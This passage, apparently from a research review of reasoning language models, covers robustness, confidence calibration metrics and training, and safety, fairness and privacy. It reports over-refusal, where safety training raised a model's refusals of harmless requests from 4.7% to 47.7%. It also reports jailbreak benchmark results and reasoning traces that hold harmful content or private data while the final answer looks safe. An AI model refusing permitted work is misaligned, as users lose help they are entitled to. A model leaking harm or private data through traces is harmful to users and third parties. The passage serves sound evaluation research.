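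Errors in the altered questions can make a model seem less robust than it is. *PolyMath* used GPT-4o for its first translations, and language experts found content errors in 20% of the hardest problems in Swahili and in Thai, compared with 0.8% in French. Without the experts' corrections, these errors would have counted against the models being tested. Huang and colleagues checked every case where o1-mini's answer differed from their own. This removes errors that would have counted against o1-mini, but it can miss problems where o1-mini and the annotator made the same mistake.

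A single failure is poor evidence because a model's answers can vary from run to run. When Huang and colleagues repeated the round-table problem 20 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered it correctly in half the runs, and only 30% of its errors came from falling back on the original condition. Small differences between averages can also mislead. One of the strongest models in *PolyMath* scored 45.6% in Portuguese and 40.0% in English on the hardest level. The gap is seven problems out of 125, too few to conclude that the model reasons better in Portuguese.

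A change in difficulty is the hardest confounder to remove. The hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* need more advanced skills by design, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes them as more complex to solve. A fall of 16 points therefore reflects both misapplied habits and harder mathematics. RoR-Bench has a different problem, because its originals were chosen from problems that leading models could already solve, which guarantees a high starting score. If every problem is too hard, differences in scores disappear. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) leaves out PolyMath's hardest level because the models it tests do badly there in every language.

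Huang and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by giving models the same hard version of each problem with and without the original problem and its solution. The example helped with some problems and misled the models on others, so most models gained less than 5 points overall. Difficulty was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why some right answers became wrong when the example was added. Chance can explain some of these reversals, since a model that solves a problem half the time will often change its answer on a second attempt. Finding out how many would require running each condition several times.

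## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Users who see only one response can't tell how often the model would repeat it, but they can ask the model how confident it is. The number it gives is reliable only to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Wang and colleagues' survey has no section on calibration, so the evidence comes from separate studies, most of them from 2026. Their results conflict on whether reasoning improves calibration.

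### How to score confidence

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

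The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the result $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

Each answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.285. Lower is better for both measures.

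Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. In the example it is 0.5, because half the right answers and half the wrong ones have a confidence of 0.9.

The table compares this model with three others that also get six answers out of ten right.

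| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers (three right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 on the six right answers, 0.91 on the four wrong ones | 0.33 or 0.39 | 0.333 | 1.00 |

A model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in practice. After one kind of training, a 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of only 0.023 on mathematics problems but an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is chance.

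The model in the bottom row has the opposite fault. Its confidence scores are far too high, but a user who rejected every answer scored below 0.93 would keep all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.33 if one bin covers 0.9 to 1, and 0.39 if 0.91 and 0.95 fall into separate bins, so ECE values are comparable only when they are computed with the same bins.

The Brier score reflects both faults. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, it splits into

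$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The left-hand sum measures poor calibration. The right-hand sum measures poor discrimination and is large when the bins mix right and wrong answers. In the worked example, the sums are 0.045 and 0.24, so most of the score comes from poor discrimination.

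A low ECE can also hide calibration errors that cancel out. If half the questions are hard and half are easy, a model that states 0.7 confidence on every question but gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right has an ECE of zero. This model would fail to meet the standard of multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups of questions as well as overall.

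### Three sources of confidence

A confidence figure can come from at least three places:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them.
- Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer, the same count that self-consistency voting uses.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how likely it is to be right.

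A long trace affects token probability most directly. If the trace on the coat question ends with "so the final price is 4% lower", the model will almost certainly choose option B next. The probability of "B" then mostly reflects how well the answer fits the trace, whether or not the trace is right. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, a model has to read a length from an image, and its probability for the wrong answer, 3 inches, rises sharply as the trace converges on that figure.

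Sampling agreement avoids this problem because the model writes a new trace for each sample, and on a hard question the traces may reach different conclusions. But sampling takes several times as much computation, and agreement is misleading when the samples repeat the same mistake. The trace's effect on stated confidence is harder to predict. A model that rereads its trace might detect a doubtful step and lower its stated confidence, or it might raise it because the argument reads well.

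Welch and colleagues tested four models that accept images, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Each model answered every set with and without a prompt to reason first, giving 16 comparisons. With reasoning, the ECE of token probability got worse in 13 of them, while the ECE of sampling agreement improved in all 16. Some of the improved figures were still poor, with a range of 0.10 to 0.54.

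They also asked each model whether its answer was right and took the probability of "yes" over "no" as its self-reported confidence. This is related to stated confidence, but the model never writes a number. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in ten comparisons and worsened it in six. Calibration worsened for all four models on questions that need outside knowledge about a picture, where reasoning also lowered every model's accuracy. It improved for all four on visual mathematics and expert-level exam questions.

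Welch and colleagues measured discrimination with a score that is 1 when confidence ranks the answers perfectly and 0 when the ranking is random. They compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, an ordinary one that answered directly and one trained to reason. On visual mathematics, the reasoning version was more accurate (80% versus 64%). Its discrimination score was lower when confidence was measured by token probability (0.01 versus 0.43), but higher when it was measured by agreement among sampled answers (0.77 versus 0.35).

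The best evidence that mentioning the final answer in a reasoning trace inflates confidence comes from a masking experiment. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 traces that mentioned the answer, blanked out every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Trace length does not explain the inflated confidence, since longer traces tended to come with lower confidence.

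Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. When the ordinary Qwen model reasoned about pet breeds, the ECE of sampling agreement improved from 0.14 to 0.10, but its ranking score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

### Why studies of reasoning and confidence disagree

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the most favourable account of reasoning models. They asked 11 models to state their confidence as a number on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. They report an average correlation of 0.94 between confidence and the actual probability of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the other six.

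Those two figures appear to come from LifeEval alone, because only LifeEval supplies the correct probability for each answer. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model must predict when the person will die and state how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from official US life tables. On other questions, an experimenter knows only whether each answer was right, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have a low correlation between confidence and correctness. The correlation is about 0.41 for the model in the earlier table that states 0.8 and 0.4. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, because it would stay the same if the model added 0.2 to every number.

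Averaging the published ECE of each model gives a less one-sided picture.

| Questions | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| LifeEval | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| True-or-false trivia | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| School science | 0.06 | 0.07 |

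The advantage is large on LifeEval and the logic puzzles but small elsewhere. Some of the remaining error is fairly harmless underconfidence. In reading comprehension, for example, OpenAI's o3 had an expected calibration error of 0.22 because it got 98% right at an average confidence of 76%.

Familiarity with the life tables may have improved calibration. A model acting as judge found that about half of o3's answers, and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly used specific table values. This can't be the whole explanation, because two Claude models almost never showed signs of this and still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 and 0.06. But GPT-4o, a chat model that showed no such signs, was only slightly worse at 0.09.

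Michael and colleagues sorted the models by how companies market them, which makes the grouping doubtful. The two Claude models in the reasoning group solved only 42% and 45% of the logic puzzles, while the other three models in that group solved at least 95%, so Claude may have run without long thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the non-reasoning group, solved 97%. The study is good evidence that some models state well-calibrated confidence on some tasks, but weaker evidence that long reasoning traces explain the calibration.

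Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that more reasoning can make a model overconfident. In their account, a model commits to a guess early, and each further step supports that guess and raises confidence without improving accuracy. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 47 trick questions, using prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning.

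| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 74% | 98% | 25 points | 0.015 |

The published values for expected calibration error (ECE) can't be right. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, because positive and negative gaps in different bins can cancel in the overall gap but not in ECE. Without reasoning, ECE must be at least 0.49, but the published value is 0.044.

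The narrowing gap between confidence and accuracy is evidence against the title's claim. Confidence rose by about three points between no reasoning and the longest reasoning, but accuracy rose by 28, so the model became less overconfident. Overconfidence increased only between the two middle settings, which could be chance with so few questions. The rise in accuracy also shows that the model often abandoned its early guess. Only 42% of responses contained a readable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that uncertain responses may have been excluded more often, which would exaggerate overconfidence at every setting.

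Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. With the same models and questions, Welch and colleagues would have reached opposite conclusions about reasoning if they had used only token probability or only sampling agreement. Their finding about token probability doesn't contradict a finding that stated confidence scores are accurate, because a reasoning trace can make the answer's words predictable without making the model state a high score.

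The effect of reasoning on stated confidence also depends on the task. On LifeEval, a model can work out a probability from facts about the population, so reasoning can directly improve the probability it states. On a trick question, there is always a plausible argument for a wrong answer. With images, a model may reason its way to certainty about something that the picture leaves unclear. Welch and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues as finding that slow, deliberate reasoning can improve self-reported confidence on text, so the results with images may not apply to text. All the models in these three comparisons date from 2025 or earlier.

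### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answer, so the model gains nothing by stating an accurate number. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues, adds a penalty based on the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence stated after answering, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

Suppose that the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

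$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 1 earns 0.40 and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. Accuracy still pays, because an honest model earns $p^2$. Without the separate reward for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

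Finlay and colleagues argue that the right target for a model's stated confidence depends on when the model states it. Before thinking, the model has seen only the question, so it should estimate how often it solves that question. After thinking, it should estimate how likely the particular answer it has written is to be right. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state both estimates. If a model gets six of eight attempts at a question right, the target before thinking is 0.75 for all eight. The target after thinking is 1 for each of the six right answers and 0 for the other two.

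They compared methods on two models, using the same training data and algorithm. In DCPO-lite, a simplified version of another team's method, the model states its confidence as a single number after the answer. The target for that number is halfway between the success rate on the question and the result of that attempt. Each table cell gives the result for the 7-billion-parameter model, then the 30-billion-parameter one.

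| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format only | 0.208 / 0.137 | 0.644 / 0.609 | 76% / 75% |
| RLVR | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.502 / 0.528 | 79% / 83% |
| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.753 / 0.807 | 79% / 83% |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 / 0.027 | 0.780 / 0.811 | 79% / 82% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.806 / 0.797 | 78% / 82% |

RLVR improved accuracy but left stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. All three calibration rewards largely fixed this with little loss of accuracy. CALIBER's advantage is clear for the smaller model but not for the larger one. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on, so the figures probably make every method look somewhat better than it is.

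Results on other kinds of questions are more informative, because the checkpoint was fixed before these tests. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, CALIBER gave the larger model an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the next best method. On SimpleQA's factual questions, both models answered only about 5% correctly, and CALIBER's ECE was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger. A model trained to be calibrated on mathematics can still be badly overconfident about facts it doesn't know.

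To test whether matching the targets matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. On the three unfamiliar sets of questions, ECE was higher with the swapped targets in all six comparisons, but on the original mathematics problems the smaller model's ECE was slightly lower with them (0.024 against 0.028). The comparison may not be entirely fair for the larger model, because CALIBER began with a 100-step warm-up for that model on the number stated before thinking, while the only warm-up described for the swapped version lasted 400 steps.

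The two numbers also show how much the model's own trace informs its confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and fell by 4 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction, but small.

### When confidence collapses to a few values

A calibration reward can teach a model only about the confidence values it states during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), a study unconnected with the survey, Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled stated confidence from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5, and the models gave high values to wrong answers too.

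They show mathematically why training struggles to correct this. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question but gives a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. Giving 0.3 would receive a much higher reward, but the training signal towards it is only about 0.004. If the model gave each value half the time, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

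When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower. The model mostly switched between a few high confidence values, which brought its average confidence close to its average accuracy.

Finlay and colleagues found that RLCR improved AUROC by 0.11 for their smaller model and 0.20 for their larger one. The studies used different models and training problems, and a wider initial spread of confidence values could explain the better result, though neither study tests this. Finlay and colleagues did see a similar collapse in the confidence stated before thinking. Their training compares attempts at the same question, and attempts with nearly identical confidence values earn nearly identical rewards, so the model has little to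 learn from unless CALIBER includes the warm-up.

Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a different remedy, CalibSFT, which uses supervised training to spread out the numbers before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each with

$$c_i^* = \tfrac{1}{2} q + \tfrac{1}{2} z_i,$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 that are right and $z_i$ is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 are right, each right response gets 0.7 and each wrong one 0.2. The average over all 50 is 0.4, the true success rate. Because many questions are always or never solved, 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers draw equally many examples for each value. The model learns low confidence from wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from right ones.

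Calibration and discrimination reportedly improved with five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy was similar. The training pairs the model's own failures with low confidence scores, which ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) never does.

### Whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty

Many traces express confidence in words such as "clearly" or "wait, maybe" instead of numbers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2026) asks whether such wording matches the model's internal uncertainty. For each step, a judge model scores how decisive the wording is, $D$, from 0 to 1. The researchers compare this with an estimate of internal confidence, $C$:

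$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

This test measures faithfulness, not accuracy, so a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence would score well if its wording sounded equally confident. One 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered only 6% of a set of expert-level questions correctly, yet its average decisiveness (0.68) nearly matched its average token-based confidence (0.73).

Small differences in $F$ mean little because $C$ is hard to measure. The researchers estimated it in three ways, using hidden states, token probabilities and agreement among resampled versions of a step. On the same steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.21 with the hidden-state estimate, 0.45 with the token estimate and 0.16 with the resampling estimate. The token estimate also needs an arbitrary conversion to fit the scale from 0 to 1, and a different conversion would change $F$.

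The effect of reasoning training was larger. The researchers compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of a Llama model fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its hidden-state confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A Qwen model changed in the same way. Both models wrote with more hesitation and self-correction after fine-tuning, but neither the hidden-state nor the token estimate of their confidence fell. Users who read "wait, maybe" in such a trace as a sign of real doubt could therefore be mistaken. Prompting the reasoning models to express uncertainty faithfully made them more accurate, but on average it barely changed how well their wording matched their internal confidence.

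## Safety, fairness and privacy when a model reasons

A model can refuse a dangerous request after writing a reasoning trace that contains much of what the user asked for. Whether the response counts as safe then depends on whether the tester scores the final answer, the trace or both. Testing how reasoning affects safety also requires a comparison with a model that is otherwise the same but doesn't reason. Wang and colleagues judge overall that reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models or more so, and that judgement depends on such comparisons.

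### Scoring the trace and the answer separately

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 disguised ones from WildJailbreak. The Llama-Guard classifier rated the safety of each response, including its reasoning trace. With random sampling off, the share of safe responses on StrongReject ranged from 19.2% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview. On WildJailbreak, no model scored above 67.2%.

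For the DeepSeek-R1 family, they also scored the trace and the answer separately.

| Trace | Answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 63.5% of answers were safe, but only 42.8% of reasoning traces were. On WildJailbreak, 57.1% of answers and 55.5% of traces were safe, a gap too small to mean much because the classifier agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. An unsafe trace strongly predicted an unsafe answer. On StrongReject, 61% of unsafe traces ended in an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of safe traces.

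*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found the traces of R1 models less safe than their answers, on four sets of harmful requests. The gap looks much larger in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a test called Beyond Safe Answers. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 99.0% for its answers and 48.9% for its traces, and R1 scored 94.6% and 38.0%. But for Sun and colleagues, a safe trace must recognise the harmful intent as well as avoid harmful content. If the test scores traces the same way, a harmless trace that never mentions the danger would also lower the score, so these figures don't show that half of Claude's traces contained dangerous material.

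An unsafe trace does direct harm only if someone can read it. DeepSeek-R1 shows its traces to users, while OpenAI's o-series models don't. Developers can hide traces from users and still use them for monitoring.

### The same model with and without a trace

Jiang and colleagues also varied how much the distilled R1 models reasoned, leaving their weights unchanged. On StrongReject, the 70-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 55.3% of the time by default, 99.7% when forced to leave its reasoning trace empty, and 86.9% when forced to reason for longer.

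Leaving out the trace removes any harmful text in it, which can explain only part of the gain. Only 63.5% of the answers in the table were safe on StrongReject, whereas every distilled model scored at least 95% with an empty trace, so the answers themselves must have become safer. This is good evidence that these models' usual reasoning led them towards harmful answers. But longer reasoning also helped, so the harm doesn't simply grow with the trace's length. Jiang and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning gives the model a chance to reconsider.

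### R1 against V3

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, and which one is safer depends on the test. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer on AirBench, while Ying and colleagues found V3 safer on CNSafe. Wang and colleagues also report that R1 was safer on two sets of disguised requests, WildGuard Jailbreak and CNSafe_RT, because it identified the danger in its reasoning traces. The size of V3's advantage on CNSafe is uncertain because the two Wang surveys differ on what the 21.7% figure measures.

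A different mix of topics alone can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 10% of questions about weapons and 40% of questions about hacking, while another gives them to 20% of each. The first model looks safer on a test with 80% weapons questions and 20% hacking questions, where it fails 16% of the time, but worse if those proportions are swapped, because it then fails 34% of the time. The survey gives a similar explanation: differences in training data leave models unevenly sensitive to different topics. It reports that R1 is especially weak on cybersecurity.

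### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, followed a model through reasoning training and then safety training. They began with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. They used two alternative sets of examples. Those in SafeChain, created by Jiang and colleagues, have long reasoning traces, while those in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed trace followed by a refusal.

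| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy in the last two rows the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it formally. If $J$ is a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards, the tax is

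$$\mathcal{T} = \max\bigl(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\, 0\bigr).$$

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 30.9 points for DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training.

Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain preserves reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues dispute this, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues trained models distilled from R1, using examples written by another such model. When Huang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model of this kind on SafeChain, its accuracy on GPQA fell by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples do less damage when they resemble a model's earlier training. LIMO-32B had different reasoning training, and its accuracy fell by 8 points, while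 harmful answers didn't become rarer.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, training a 7-billion-parameter model on SafeChain raised its safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4% to 53.4% and barely changed its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Training on the same requests with GPT-3.5's answers raised safe responses to 95.2%, but lowered the coding score from 39.3% to 14.5%.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the tax: better safety examples and changes to the training algorithm. Sun and colleagues' method is of the latter kind. Let $g_s$ be the change in the weights that most improves safety, and $g_r$ the one that most improves reasoning. If they conflict, so that $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

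$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$, the corrected change is $(0, 1)$, which still improves safety but no longer opposes $g_r$. The correction protects reasoning only to the extent that each training step is small.

The method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five general tests by 0.7 points, while the alternatives lowered it by between 1.6 and 5.6. The researchers were testing their own method, and they exaggerate slightly when they describe it as "eliminating" the tax. Their 671-billion-parameter model also lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

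Besides lowering accuracy, Sun and colleagues' safety training made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when the training included harmless examples.

### A wider test from 2026

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy and questions about recent events. They tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and scored only the final answers. They grouped the reasoning models by whether the developer used supervised training on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger model. The table gives some of the averages under neutral instructions.

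| Measure | Chat models | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing a toxic text | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to judge | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The headline chart combines results from models trained in different ways. The safety figure comes from distilled models, the stereotyping figure from reinforcement learning, and the other four from supervised training. The chart suggests a decline in all six areas, including a fall in safety from 80% to 20%, but it leaves out some large differences between training methods. For privacy, it includes only the supervised result. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal data, the supervised models leaked it in 82.7% of cases, compared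 with 22.4% for the chat models and 5.1% for the distilled models.

Kini and colleagues suggest that training shifts a model's behaviour as a whole, and that larger shifts do more damage. They measured the shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each of three 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models and its chat counterpart. On moral questions, the divergence was about 410 for the supervised model, 27 for the distilled one and 19 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. These values fit the drop in correct judgements fairly well. On toxicity prompts, the distilled model had shifted slightly more than the one trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346), yet distilled models were on average much less toxic. The divergence also adds up over all the words in a response, so it tends to be larger for longer responses.

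### What the comparisons hold fixed

The chat models that Kini and colleagues describe as matched baselines don't match the distilled models. They compare DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Jiang and colleagues list the DeepSeek model's starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. None of the four distilled models began as the chat version. They may never have had the safety training that the chat models received, so the fall in safety from 80% to 20% doesn't show that learning to reason caused the fall. Huang and colleagues make the same mistake with their DeepSeek model, though not with s1.1-32B.

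| Comparison | What stays the same | Result for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 models with and without a trace (Jiang and colleagues) | All the weights | Safer without a trace |
| s1.1-32B and Qwen-32B-Instruct (Huang and colleagues) | Starting model | Reasoning model much less safe |
| R1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Jiang and colleagues) | Starting model | Reasoning model somewhat less safe |
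| R1 and V3 (in Wang and colleagues' survey) | Pre-trained base, but not later training | Depends on the test |
| Distilled models and chat models (Kini and colleagues) | Model family and size | Reasoning models much less safe |
| R1 and o3-mini (in Wang and colleagues' survey) | Nothing | o3-mini safer; both reason |

Comparing models that share a starting model still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Kini and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. A fair control would be a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on the same problems with short answers and no reasoning traces. Without that control, some of the increase in harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from training on reasoning traces.

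The survey's judgement on safety is therefore well supported for open models whose developers taught them to reason without renewing their safety training, but much less so for reasoning models in general. The survey itself exempts o1 and o3-mini, and Sun and colleagues made reasoning models far safer with further training. The commercial models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, also gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, though on one test and without a comparison model. Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it remains unclear whether reasoning makes those models more or less safe.

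### Fairness

A fairness test can compare how a model treats different groups or check whether it endorses stereotypes. Lin and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, compared groups by rewriting questions from standard English into African American Vernacular English. The rewriting does not change the answers, so a model that does worse on the rewritten questions serves speakers of that dialect less well. The study found this bias in several leading models, and prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduced it but did not remove it.

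Reasoning can make a model more accurate in both standard English and a dialect without closing the gap between them. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 88% in standard English and from 70% to 82% in the dialect. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the model still serves speakers of the dialect worse.

Cantini and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using a benchmark called CLEAR-Bias. According to the survey, they found that models with built-in reasoning were more vulnerable to bias, though slightly safer than ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding, because a model can answer questions in two dialects equally well and still be easy to lead into a biased statement.

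The evidence on fairness is too limited to support a general conclusion. The survey's chapter covers few works, and several of them study prompting rather than reasoning models. Kini and colleagues report more recent results on stereotyping, but these cover small models, rely on a language model as judge and differ greatly between training methods. They also reviewed eight model reports or groups of reports, three of which included tests of stereotyping or bias.

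### Privacy

When a model reasons about what to keep private, it can write private information into its trace. For example, a user might give an assistant a medical letter and ask it to write to an employer about a week's absence. The trace might read "The letter says she has epilepsy, but the employer doesn't need to know that," while the message mentions only a medical appointment. A tester who scored only the message would find nothing wrong, but anyone who could read the trace or a log of it would see the diagnosis.

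According to Wang and colleagues, Green and colleagues (2025) found that additional reasoning could make final answers more cautious while the reasoning traces revealed more sensitive data. Kini and colleagues found that distilled models leaked less personal data, but this is only partly reassuring because they didn't score the traces.

A similar problem arises when developers use unlearning to remove a person's details or a copyrighted text from a model. Yoon and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on reasoning models using the R-TOFU benchmark, and concluded that training a model to forget only the final answer is not enough. For example, a model might reply that it doesn't know where an author was born after naming the town in its trace. Another study in the survey largely agreed, and proposed a method that also scrambles the model's internal representations of the reasoning steps.

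These findings show that a trace is an extra place where private information can appear, but not that reasoning models disclose more in their answers. Kini and colleagues tested how often models revealed personal data from earlier in the prompt when asked for it directly. Supervised reasoning models did so more often than chat models (96.7% of cases compared with 86.3%), while distilled reasoning models did so less often (81.5%).
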